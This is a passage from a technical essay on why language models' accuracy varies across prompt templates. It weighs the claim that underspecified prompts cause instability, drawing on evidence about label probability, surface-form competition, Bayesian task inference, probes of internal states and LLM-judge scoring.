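On MMLU, every base model has a group of minimal templates that score at or below chance. If those are excluded, LLaMA-3.2 scores as well with minimal templates as with the better instruction templates, and LLaMA-2 scores nearly 5 points higher with minimal templates. Only LLaMA-3.1 benefits from the instruction itself.

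### When instructions lowered accuracy

LLaMA-3.2 showed the contrary result on film reviews, but its instruction templates also split seven to three, and only the three did much harm. The seven averaged 84.26%, close to the 85.45% of the seven most accurate minimal templates, while the other three averaged 62.04%. Those three account for most of the 5-point drop in mean accuracy, and the gap between the two groups accounts for 73% of the variance among the instruction templates.

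Missing information is an unlikely explanation for those three failures, because all ten templates name the task, list both labels and end in "Sentiment:". Three templates write the labels as "negative or positive", while the other seven separate them with a semicolon, but nobody has shown that these are the three that failed. It is easy to find a feature shared by three templates after the fact, so the matching count is weak evidence. The inference about the MMLU cue deserves some of the same suspicion, although the mechanism there is more plausible.

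On AG News, the instruction templates are poorly written. None of them identifies the text as news, although half of the minimal templates use the word "news". The model has to give the topic of "the sentence", but the category "world" makes much more sense as a newspaper section than as the topic of a sentence. The instructions also shorten "science and technology" to "technology", so an article about a comet has no fitting label. One template has "Topic:" both before and after the article, apparently by mistake.

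These flaws may explain why accuracy fell, although no experiment has tested this. If they do, the AG News result is only weak evidence against specifying the task, because in one respect the minimal templates would have been better specified than the instructions Pecher and colleagues compared them with. The gap for LLaMA-3.2 is too large to dismiss, since even its lower group of minimal templates (53.51%) beat its higher group of instruction templates (46.69%).

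### What the comparison can't separate

An instruction template for SST2 differs from a minimal one in several ways. It states the task, lists the labels, usually restricts the output to them, marks the parts of the prompt with "Sentence:" and "Sentiment:", and puts most of its text before the review. Any of these differences could explain a rise in accuracy, so an evaluator can't tell from this comparison whether to write a longer task description or just add the two labels.

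The instruction templates also resemble one another more than the minimal ones do, partly because GPT-4o wrote some of them from examples of the others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt variants as interchangeable measurements of the same thing only if they share the task, answer format, scoring and amount of reasoning, among other things. The ten instruction templates for film reviews come close to meeting these conditions, but the ten minimal ones don't. A lower deviation among the instruction templates therefore doesn't show that the model has become less sensitive to wording alone.

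Ten templates are also few for comparing variances. If the templates' accuracies were independent draws from normal distributions, one variance would have to be about four times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard test. For base LLaMA-3.1 on SST2, the ratio is only 2.9. For LLaMA-3.2 it is 5.5, but in the direction that contradicts the hypothesis, and the 5-point drop in its mean has a standard error of about 4.3 and could well be chance. These figures are a rough guide, because the test's assumptions fit badly when accuracies fall into two clusters. But they suggest that the fall in LLaMA-3.1's standard deviation from 7.25 to 4.28 is weaker evidence than it looks. The fall on MMLU is far too large for this objection to apply.

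The models are another limitation. All three come from one developer, none has more than 13 billion parameters, and the LLaMA-3.1 model dates from July 2024, so we can't tell from these results how much an instruction would help a current model.

Pecher and colleagues conclude that underspecification is "a primary driver of LLM prompt sensitivity". In their results section, they write more cautiously that the problem "cannot be fixed solely by using instruction prompt formats". Removing most of the variation takes in-context examples and instruction-tuned models. Examples arguably supply missing information too, which would fit the conclusion, but the researchers also attribute part of the variation to a different cause, models and prompts that don't suit the task.

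Calling underspecification the primary cause of prompt sensitivity would require estimating its share of the variation and comparing that with the shares of other causes. Switching from minimal to instruction prompts removed about 65% of the variance for base LLaMA-3.1 on SST2 and almost all of it on MMLU, but multiplied the variance by more than five for LLaMA-3.2 on SST2. The abstract's claim that underspecification explains "a significant portion" of prompt sensitivity fits these results much better than the claim that it is the primary cause.

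### Removing only the instruction

A cleaner test would delete only the instruction from a complete prompt. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, did this with MMLU and with MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. Their full prompt opens with "Pick the correct option (A, B, C, or D). Respond with only the letter." The question, the options and the cue "Answer:" follow. The shortened prompt omits the opening instruction but keeps the options and the answer cue, so the cue can't explain any difference in results.

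They ran both prompts on 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using three kinds of option labels: letters, numbers and Roman numerals. The spread across the three formats measures sensitivity to surface variation. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the right label exactly.

On MMLU, removing the instruction lowered mean accuracy by 1.87 points with numbers as labels, 5.71 with letters and 10.84 with Roman numerals. The drops with numbers and Roman numerals were statistically significant, but the drop with letters wasn't. On MMLU-Pro, all three were significant. The spread in accuracy grew by about 9 points on average on MMLU and about 6 on MMLU-Pro. These results support Pecher and colleagues on both accuracy and variance. The same three label formats appear with and without the instruction, so the comparison avoids the problem of dissimilar templates.

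Individual models differed widely from these averages. Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model supports the hypothesis most clearly. With the instruction, its accuracy was between 68% and 71% in every format. Without it, accuracy stayed at about 70% with numbers but fell to 38% with letters and 26% with Roman numerals. Four of the 17 models, including this one, account for more than four-fifths of the total growth in spread on MMLU. In six models, the spread shrank when the instruction was removed. The two smallest Qwen models became 10 and 15 points more accurate with letters, perhaps because they handled the longer prompt badly.

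Instructions also left a lot of variation. With the full prompt, the 20 tuned models that Lim and Lim tested averaged 63% when the options were labeled with numbers and 33% when they were labeled with Roman numerals. The instruction listed the permitted labels and told the model to answer with only a label, so it is hard to say what else the prompt should have specified. Exact matching makes the gap look larger, because a model that answers "2" instead of "II" gets no credit even if it chose the right option. Removing the instruction also removed the order to respond with only the label, so under this scoring rule the resulting drop reflects formatting errors as well as lost accuracy.

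### Which part of the instruction matters?

Other studies have varied the parts of a prompt separately, and their results suggest that information about the labels matters. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023) deleted different kinds of information from task definitions and found that label information was especially important, while descriptions of the input contributed little. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) changed one feature of the prompt at a time in a task with ordered categories. Removing the description of the possible labels lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, but replacing the separator with a space or a tab lowered it by 4.4 to 5.5 points, even though that change removes no information.

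However, changing one feature at a time can miss interactions between features. For example, a list of labels may help only if the prompt also has an answer cue, and an evaluator who removes the list from a single complete prompt won't discover that. A factorial design can detect these interactions because it tests every combination of features.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested how six parts of a prompt affect yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. The parts were a role for the model, a definition of the topic, classification rules, standard wording for the label, a description of the original study and its data, and a request to reason step by step. They ran every combination of these parts, 64 prompts per study, on seven open models, including LLaMA-3.1-8B, and estimated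 how much each part changed the average agreement with three human coders.

Classification rules helped most, raising agreement by about 3.1 percentage points. The label wording added 1.6 and the role 1.3, while the definition and the reasoning request added about 0.6 each. The description of the study had almost no effect. If these effects add up, the full prompt gains about 7.5 points over the barest one. This is less than the 16 points that base LLaMA-3.1 gained on SST2, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks, models and barest prompts all differ.

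Nakamura and colleagues also looked at which texts caused the answers to change. If *p* is the share of the 64 prompts under which a model answers "yes" to a text, their measure of disagreement is

$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

The score is 0 when all prompts produce the same answer and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the studies where the human coders agreed relatively well overall, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 0.084 on texts that all three coders labelled the same way and 0.181 on texts they disagreed on. Five of the other six models followed the same pattern, and the exception was Mistral 7B, the oldest model.

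Part of a model's sensitivity to the prompt therefore comes from the test items. A lukewarm film review may be so close to the border between positive and negative that a trivial rewording of the prompt changes the answer. An instruction that lists the two labels doesn't resolve that ambiguity, but clearer rules for choosing between them might. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one study to include explicit guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the human coders. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B agreed less, which again suggests that weaker models can do worse with a longer prompt.

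### A design that would settle more

For the dispute over underspecification, the useful parts to vary would be the task statement (*T*), the list of labels (*L*), the restriction on the output (*R*) and the answer cue (*C*). Each is present or absent, which makes 16 combinations. With $x_T$ equal to 1 when the task statement is present and 0 when it is absent, and likewise for the others, the accuracy of template *j* is

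$$A_j = \beta_0 + \beta_T x_T + \beta_L x_L + \beta_R x_R + \beta_C x_C + \beta_{LC}\, x_L x_C + \cdots + e_j$$

Each β with a single-letter subscript is the effect of adding that part to a prompt that has none of the others. $\beta_{LC}$ is the gain or loss from having both the labels and the cue, beyond their separate effects, and the dots stand for the remaining combinations. The last term, $e_j$, is the effect of the particular template's wording and layout.

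Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, fitted models of this kind on a much larger scale, but with a single test item, the sum "3+2=". They combined eight instruction choices, including no instruction, with every subset of ten solved examples, half of them wrong, to produce 8,192 prompts. The separate effects of the parts explained 72% of the variation in performance for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Wrong examples lowered performance in both models. The instructions were less predictable, and helpful and misleading ones had contradictory effects. An experiment on one sum is weak evidence about text classification, but it shows that testing the parts in combination is feasible and that an instruction's effect doesn't always match its meaning.

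To measure variance as well as accuracy, an evaluator would need several templates for each of the 16 combinations. The evaluator could apply the same ten changes of punctuation, capitals and spacing to every combination, which would give 160 templates per dataset. The standard deviation of $e_j$ within a combination would then measure sensitivity to surface variation at a fixed level of information. Nakamura and colleagues varied the parts of the prompt without repeating each combination in several surface forms. Lim and Lim did vary the surface form, but they kept or deleted the instruction as a block.

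If underspecification makes models unstable, this standard deviation should shrink as the prompt gains information. If it stays the same, the low deviations among instruction templates came from their similar wording. If the answer cue accounts for most of the improvement on MMLU, much of the apparent benefit of instructions came from the word "Answer:".

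## Why does a minimal prompt make a model's answers unstable?

A minimal prompt makes a model's answers unstable because the model has to infer the task, so the template's wording can determine which label gets the highest probability. Pecher and colleagues attribute the instability to the tiny probabilities that labels receive under minimal prompts, which they think make the choice between labels close to random. Their own results on AG News contradict this explanation. Tiny probabilities can still rank the labels correctly, and the ranking is wrong mainly when the model's other interpretations of the prompt favour the wrong label.

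### The proposed mechanism

After "My feedback to the film is", a model spreads its probability over "that", "very", "mixed" and hundreds of other words, which leaves little for the labels "positive" and "negative". For base LLaMA-3.1 on SST2, "positive" had an average probability of 0.019 under the minimal templates and "negative" had 0.006, so their combined probability, or label mass, was about 0.025. Under the instruction templates, the averages were 0.298 and 0.228, a label mass of 0.53.

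Label-probability scoring compares only the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". Suppose a review has these average probabilities, and a new wording moves 0.01 of probability from "positive" to "negative". Under the minimal prompt, the answer changes to "negative", which has a probability of 0.016 against 0.009 for "positive". Under the instruction prompt, the answer stays "positive", at 0.288 against 0.238.

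This example assumes that a new wording moves a fixed amount of probability, but there is no reason to expect that. Dividing one softmax probability by another gives

$$\frac{p(\text{positive})}{p(\text{negative})} = e^{\,z_{\text{positive}} - z_{\text{negative}}}$$

The probabilities of other tokens don't affect which of the two labels is more likely. If a rewording only makes "that" a much more likely continuation, both labels lose probability in the same proportion and the answer stays the same. For example, if the labels' probabilities fall from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.0002 and 0.0001, the first label is still twice as likely as the second. To reverse the answer, the rewording has to change the difference between the two labels' logits, and a low total probability on the labels doesn't by itself make that easier.

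The next table gives the average label mass for the three base models, added up from the published probabilities of the individual labels.

| Base model | Dataset | Minimal | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | SST2 | 0.025 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | MMLU | 0.075 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | AG News | 0.0006 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | SST2 | 0.008 | 0.39 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | MMLU | 0.051 | 0.021 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | AG News | 0.0003 | 0.17 |
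| LLaMA-2 | SST2 | 0.002 | 0.039 |
| LLaMA-2 | MMLU | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| LLaMA-2 | AG News | 0.0003 | 0.062 |

Instructions raised label mass in eight of the nine settings, often by a factor of ten or more. Pecher and colleagues are right about this part of the mechanism, but the logits under minimal prompts look less random than their phrase "more or less randomly distributed logits" suggests. LLaMA-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so an even distribution would give each one a probability of 0.000008. The average probability of "positive" under minimal templates is more than 2,000 times that.

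### High accuracy with almost no label mass

On AG News, base LLaMA-3.1 gave the four topic labels a combined probability of about 0.0006 under minimal templates. If the ranking of the labels were random at such low probabilities, accuracy would be about 25%. Accuracy was 75% for the minimal templates with above-average label probability and 66% for the rest, so the ranking was not random. The instruction templates had nearly 600 times the label probability but a mean accuracy of only 63%, which may have been because they were poorly written.

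The MMLU results show that the size of the label probabilities doesn't determine accuracy. With this model, the minimal MMLU templates that scored at chance gave the labels an average probability of 0.00024. The weaker group of AG News templates gave their labels about a twelfth of that, 0.00002, but still classified two-thirds of the articles correctly. With LLaMA-3.2, the average label probability on MMLU was 0.024 for the better minimal templates and 0.006 for the better instruction templates, yet both groups scored about 45.5%.

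Label probability is still a useful sign of a good template. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.757 for LLaMA-3.1, 0.532 for LLaMA-3.2 and 0.337 for LLaMA-2. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear fit on label probability would explain 57%, 28% and 11% of the variation in accuracy. Pecher and colleagues also split 18 sets of templates by label probability, and the group with higher probability was more accurate in every set. An evaluator can therefore use label probability to choose among similar templates for one dataset without the correct answers, but the AG News result shows that it can mislead when the templates are of different kinds.

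A correlation between label mass and accuracy also doesn't show that low label mass causes errors. A template that makes the task clearer should raise both, even if neither affects the other.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, had already tested the relationship between label mass and accuracy on six models and three multiple-choice datasets. One prompt format contained only the question, another added the possible answers as a list of words, and a third labeled those answers with letters. With the lettered format and one solved example, label mass was close to 100% for every model, but accuracy didn't rise with it in every model. Two base models, OPT 30B and the GPT-3 model curie, did best with the question alone, when their label mass was lowest. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged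 from −0.91 for OPT 30B on one dataset to 1.00 for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model, on all three.

The lettered format also changes the required answer from a word to a letter. A weak base model may be bad at matching letters to answers, which could explain part of the negative correlation.

In another experiment, which separates label mass from accuracy more cleanly, they gave models the MMLU answer options without the question. Label mass rose from zero to an average of 67%, but accuracy rose by only about 6 points, since a model can't do much better than guess without the question. Adding the question raised label mass by another 3 points and accuracy by about 12. This suggests that a model mostly uses the list of options to identify which words to produce and the question to rank them. An instruction that lists the labels can therefore greatly raise label mass without improving the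 model's judgment of the test item.

### Competition between wordings

If low label mass isn't harmful in itself, a minimal prompt must be able to put the labels in the wrong order for some other reason. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, proposed that different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model can give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is correct but isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little probability, so a common word such as "puddle" may get more.

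The same can happen with film reviews. Let *P*(praise) be the total probability of all continuations that praise the film, and $w_+$ the share of it that goes to the word "positive". Define *P*(criticism) and $w_-$ in the same way for "negative". Then

$$\frac{p(\text{positive})}{p(\text{negative})} = \frac{P(\text{praise})}{P(\text{criticism})} \times \frac{w_+}{w_-}$$

Competition from synonyms is harmless if "positive" and "negative" keep equal shares of the probability of their meanings. Unequal shares can cause errors, and they can make answers unstable if the difference depends on the template. Suppose a model gives praise a probability of 0.6 and criticism 0.2 under two templates. Under the first, $w_+$ is 0.02 and $w_-$ is 0.03, so "positive" scores 0.012 and "negative" scores 0.006. Under the second, the shares are 0.005 and 0.02, so "positive" scores 0.003 and "negative" scores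 0.004. The recorded answer changes even though the probabilities of praise and criticism stay the same.

Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when competition can't affect the result. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. All other strings together have 0.10, so even if every one of them meant "puddle", its total would only be 0.45. In general, competition can't change the answer if

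$$1 - \text{label mass} < p(\text{top label}) - p(\text{second label})$$

The gap on the right can't be larger than the label mass, so the condition can hold only when label mass is above one half. With a label mass of 0.025, competition could in principle reverse any answer. With 0.53, the condition holds only for test items where one label has almost all of that mass. Instructions alone therefore don't rule out competition for base LLaMA-3.1, although they leave less room for it.

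The condition shows when competition could matter. Holtzman and colleagues tried to measure how often it does by using COPA, a test in which a model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event. In the original version, GPT-3 has to complete "The bar closed because" with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". The researchers reversed the items so that the model scored the same ending, "the bar closed", after each option. Different wordings of the answer then no longer split the probability. In the original version, the log probability was about −16 for "it was 3 AM" and −20 for "it was 3:30AM", although both are good answers. After the reversal, the log probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 with either one.

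Yet the reversal hardly improved accuracy. Of eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models scored by plain probability, four did better on the reversed items, three did worse and one stayed the same, with an average gain of 0.7 points. Reversed sentences are less natural, which may have offset some of the benefit. Still, the result only weakly supports the idea that competition causes many wrong answers.

Competition also probably doesn't explain much of the variation between templates. Holtzman and colleagues designed a score that offsets competition by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral phrase. Across fifteen SST2 templates, this score raised mean accuracy for all eight models, but it also raised the standard deviation for seven. For the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, mean accuracy rose from 56.1% to 66.2% and the standard deviation from 9.0 to 15.7 points. Some of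 that increase was expected, because scores close to 50% have less room to vary. But if competition were the main source of instability, offsetting it should have reduced the deviation.

### Inferring the task from the prompt

Another account treats the prompt as evidence about which task the writer has in mind. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain how models learn from examples in a prompt. In their account, documents in the training text have a hidden theme, called a concept. A short biography, for instance, typically moves from a name to a nationality and then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the kind of document from the text so far. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the words "Marie Curie was" make "Polish" likely,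 because the examples suggest that nationality comes next.

With tasks in place of concepts, the formula is

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The model's prediction is an average over the tasks the prompt might represent, weighted by each task's probability. Xie and colleagues proved that, in an artificial language, enough examples lead to the best possible prediction if the intended concept differs enough from the others. They also trained small models on such a language, and the models learned from examples in the prompt. The proof covers examples, not instructions, so applying this weighted average to instruction prompts extends their theory.

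To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the two candidate tasks are classifying a film review and continuing it in ordinary prose. For a glowing review, the classification task gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 and "negative" 0.10. For a mixed but slightly favourable review, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48. In the continuation task, both words are rare after either review, with probabilities of 0.002 for "positive" and 0.003 for "negative".

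Let *q* be the probability that the task is classification. With a minimal prompt and *q* = 0.02, the glowing review gives

$$p(\text{positive}) = 0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.002 \approx 0.020$$

and the same sum for "negative" gives 0.005. The label mass is 0.025, as it was for LLaMA-3.1, and the answer is correct. Now suppose an instruction such as "Determine sentiment" is 55 times likelier to appear in a document where a label follows than in ordinary prose. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of classification by 55, from 0.02/0.98 to about 1.12, which raises *q* to 0.53.

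| Probability of classification (*q*) | Glowing review: "positive" / "negative" | Mixed review: "positive" / "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0200 / 0.0049 | 0.0124 / 0.0125 |
| 0.03 | 0.0289 / 0.0059 | 0.0175 / 0.0173 |
| 0.53 | 0.478 / 0.054 | 0.277 / 0.256 |

The glowing review gets the right label in every row, and would for any *q* above about 0.00125. The mixed review gets the wrong label when *q* is 0.02 and the right one when *q* is 0.03. Two minimal templates that differ only slightly in how strongly they suggest classification can therefore produce different answers to mixed reviews. Once an instruction has raised *q* to 0.53, a small change in *q* no longer changes either label. On this account, rewording a minimal prompt should change the answers to borderline reviews more often than to clear ones.

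The example also suggests why tiny probabilities worked on AG News but not on MMLU. After an article about football, "sports" is a likelier word than "business" even in ordinary prose. The right label is therefore likelier under both candidate tasks, and it hardly matters which one the model gives more weight. But a letter such as "B" has no connection with the right answer unless the model treats the text as a multiple-choice question. If the model gives that reading almost no weight, it ranks the letters by how common they are in ordinary text, and accuracy falls to chance. Pecher and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but an evaluator could do so by keeping the minimal templates and replacing the four news topics with arbitrary letters defined in the prompt. If the explanation is right, accuracy should fall towards 25%.

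Tamkin and colleagues tested how quickly models can tell from examples which of two tasks is meant. They gave models up to twenty labelled sentences and compared them with an ideal Bayesian learner, which guesses until the examples rule out one task and then makes no mistakes. If the two sentence features that define the tasks vary independently, the chance that *n* examples still fit both tasks is $1/2^{\,n-1}$, or about 6% after five examples. Every model did much worse than the ideal learner, although the best one beat the human participants. Errors that persist after the examples have ruled out one task can't be due to missing information.

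Models became much better at identifying new tasks after further training on a small set of ambiguous prompts, but not after training on a control set of unambiguous ones. The ability to infer a task from weak evidence therefore depends partly on training, so two models can react very differently to the same underspecified prompt.

Researchers disagree about whether language models perform Bayesian inference. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes several later studies that extend Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, but *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year in which models violated the martingale property. A strictly Bayesian learner must have this property, which requires that, when the order of examples doesn't matter, predictions stay the same on average after the model sees further examples drawn from its own predictions. The task-inference account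 of minimal prompts requires only that clearer evidence of a task gives that task more influence on the output, which is a much weaker condition than exact Bayesian inference.

### Reading the answer from the middle layers

Pecher and colleagues used linear probes to test whether a model solves the task under either kind of prompt and fails only at the output. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal state. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, written as a vector *h*. The probe predicts the correct label from a weighted sum of these numbers.

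They trained a separate probe for each layer, using ridge regression. For two labels coded as *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, this method finds the weights *w* that minimise

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w \cdot h_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where *i* runs over the training items. The last term penalises large weights, to stop the probe from memorising its training data. They then measured how often the probe was right on test items and averaged the results over the templates of each type.

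In the middle layers, the probes were nearly as accurate with minimal templates as with instruction templates, and both came close to the accuracy reached with solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy peaked around layer 20, then fell to about chance in the last layers. The exception was LLaMA-2, whose probes declined much earlier and never rose clearly above chance on MMLU. Pecher and colleagues conclude that underspecification has only a marginal effect on internal processing and harms performance in the final layers.

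The main objection is that a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Pecher and colleagues trained the probes on reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", so the labels defined the task. A successful probe shows that the model's state reflects whether the review is favourable, as any competent representation of the text should, but not that the model had identified the task as sentiment classification. In the Bayesian example, the probe may work equally well whether *q* is 0.02 or 0.53.

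MMLU is a stricter test than classifying the tone of a text because the model has to work out an answer. On MMLU, probes of LLaMA-3.1's middle layers performed significantly better with instruction templates. This suggests that a fuller prompt can improve the model's internal processing when the task is harder, which conflicts with the claim that the effect is marginal.

The fall to chance in the last layers is also hard to take at face value. The model computes its logits from the last layer's vector by a linear calculation, so the difference between two labels is

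$$z_{\text{positive}} - z_{\text{negative}} = (u_{\text{positive}} - u_{\text{negative}}) \cdot \tilde{h}$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the last layer's vector after rescaling and the two *u* are fixed weights for the two tokens. The model's own choice between the labels is thus a linear rule applied to the last layer. For base LLaMA-3.1 on SST2, that rule was right 85% of the time with instruction templates and 69% with minimal ones. A probe that scores near 50% on the same layer must have missed information that is there. The decline may therefore reflect a limitation of the probes more than a loss of information in the model.

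Changing the model's internal state and observing the output would give better evidence. If shifting the state along a probe's learned direction makes "positive" more likely under an instruction prompt but not under a minimal one, the model has the information in both cases but uses it only in the first. Pecher and colleagues trained a separate probe for each template, so equal accuracy doesn't show that two templates produce similar internal states. Training a probe on instruction templates and applying it to minimal ones would help test that.

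### How templates change the internal state

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared those states directly. They measured sensitivity as the difference in the log probability of the correct answer between two prompts with the same meaning. If *h* is the model's state at some layer and Δ*h* is the difference between the states for the two prompts, then a first-order approximation gives

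$$\left|\Delta \log p(\text{answer})\right| \;\lesssim\; \lVert \nabla_h \log p(\text{answer}) \rVert \times \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

The gradient, written ∇, measures how strongly a small change in the state affects the output. As long as the approximation holds, the difference in output between two states is at most the gradient's magnitude times the distance between them.

Liu and Chu tested eleven models of up to 4 billion parameters, using twelve prompt templates on 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states for two prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last. The upper limit on the difference in output also grew. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same kind moved closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive to prompts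 because the hidden states for prompts with the same meaning move further apart.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. For the image classifier, they scaled every vector to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 shows that they didn't do this for the language models, and some of the growth may come from vectors getting longer in later layers. The approximation is also meant for small distances, and a high upper limit on the difference in output doesn't make a large difference likely.

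They also replaced the state for one prompt with the state for the other at a chosen layer and let the model continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on science questions, the log probability of the correct answer originally differed between the prompts by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66. Replacing it halfway through reduced the difference to 1.06, and replacing it three-quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. Some reduction was almost inevitable, since copying a state from the second prompt makes the output resemble that prompt's output. But the gradual decline suggests that the effect of the wording builds up over many layers, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the instability starts only in the last few.

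Liu and Chu then estimated how much of the variation in the logits came from the template and how much from the question, and the template contributed more in nine of the eleven models. But a template can raise or lower the logits of all four letters together, which changes label mass without changing the answer. The twelve templates also differ in more than wording. Some end in "Answer:", others stop after the last option, and three tell the model to reply with A, B, C or D. Part of the template effect therefore comes from information that some templates leave out.

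Lu and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they used gradients to measure how strongly the output of GPT-JT-6B, an open model, depended on each token in its prompt. On SST2, the instruction and other fixed tokens averaged 12.6 on their scale, compared with 3.1 for the tokens of the review. Prompts with a wider gap tended to be less sensitive to changes in the test sentence, with a correlation of −0.76. Without one prompt that contained the correct answer, the correlation was −0.57 and no longer statistically significant.

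### Instability behind an unchanged answer

Two prompts can also produce the same answer in different ways. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* measures this by splitting a model's output into contributions from groups of words. Let *v* be the log odds that the model gives to the correct answer. For the two words in the idiom "green hand", which means a beginner, the joint contribution is

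$$I = v(\text{green, hand}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither})$$

where a mask token replaces any word that isn't listed. If the four values are 2.0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the joint contribution is 1.4, most of which comes from having both words together. The general formula extends this to groups of any size, and the contributions of all groups, added to the value for a fully masked input, equal the model's output.

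In one test question, the model had to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. When "Answers" in the template was changed to "ANSWERS", the model switched from the correct answer, dogs, to chickens. The combined contribution of "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

The sensitivity measure averages such changes over all groups with a substantial contribution under at least one of two templates. For contributions *a* and *b*, the change is

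$$\frac{|a-b|}{(|a|+|b|)/2}$$

which is 0 if they are equal and 2 if they have opposite signs. Fifty open models scored between 1.27 and 1.75 on science questions with five templates that differed only in formatting, so even the most stable model was closer to the maximum than to zero. In the individual cases examined, 60% to 80% of the substantial contributions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

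These figures probably overstate the practical problem. The measure assigns the maximum score to any change of sign, so a small contribution that drops just below zero counts as much as a complete reversal. It also relies on sentences with masked words, which are rare in normal use. In addition, unstable contributions can cancel one another out in the final answer. However, models with higher scores gave less consistent answers across templates, so the measure does reflect some real instability.

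For most of the models tested, adding one solved example to the prompt reduced measured sensitivity more than any further example did. The formatting changes were the same with and without the example, so the reduction can't come from making the templates more alike. It fits the task-inference account, in which a model with clearer evidence of the task depends less on incidental features of the prompt. But an example also shows the answer format, and this experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of clarifying the task.

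## How much of the variation comes from the way answers are scored?

When every template already states the task, scoring can account for most of the variation in average accuracy. Hua and colleagues replaced label-probability scoring with an LLM judge on a multiple-choice test, and the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across twelve templates fell from 28 points to half a point. But a better scorer doesn't help when a model does the wrong task, and it doesn't make individual answers stable. Human readers found that the same model answered some questions correctly under one template and incorrectly under another.

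### Replacing the scorer with a judge

Hua and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models, including four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (LLaMA-3.1, Qwen-2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three closed models from OpenAI and Google. Three of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice science tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the much harder GPQA Diamond). The other three require free-form answers to questions about long stories (NarrativeQA), competition math problems (MATH) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). The researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase the original prompts to produce twelve templates per benchmark, with one shared set for the multiple-choice tests.

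Their rule-based scoring differed by benchmark. For multiple choice, they used label probabilities, computed only for the four open models. For NarrativeQA, they counted the words an answer shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" earned half marks when the reference was "50 years". For MATH, a program extracted the final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equal to the reference. SimpleQA had no rule-based scorer. The LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference.

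On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under label-probability scoring ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. With the judge, it averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave almost the same result. Of the other three open models, all but Qwen-2 also varied much more under label-probability scoring.

Model rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates for the same models under both scoring methods. The last column comes from a human check on one model per benchmark.

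| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rule-based scoring | LLM judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

On GPQA, the ranking was still unstable with the judge. A typical pair of templates had a rank correlation below 0.6, which is the value when the top two of four models swap places and the bottom two do the same. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 for GPQA, but that includes the three closed models. Adding clearly stronger models tends to raise a rank correlation, because they rarely change places with the weaker ones.

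### Why label probabilities failed

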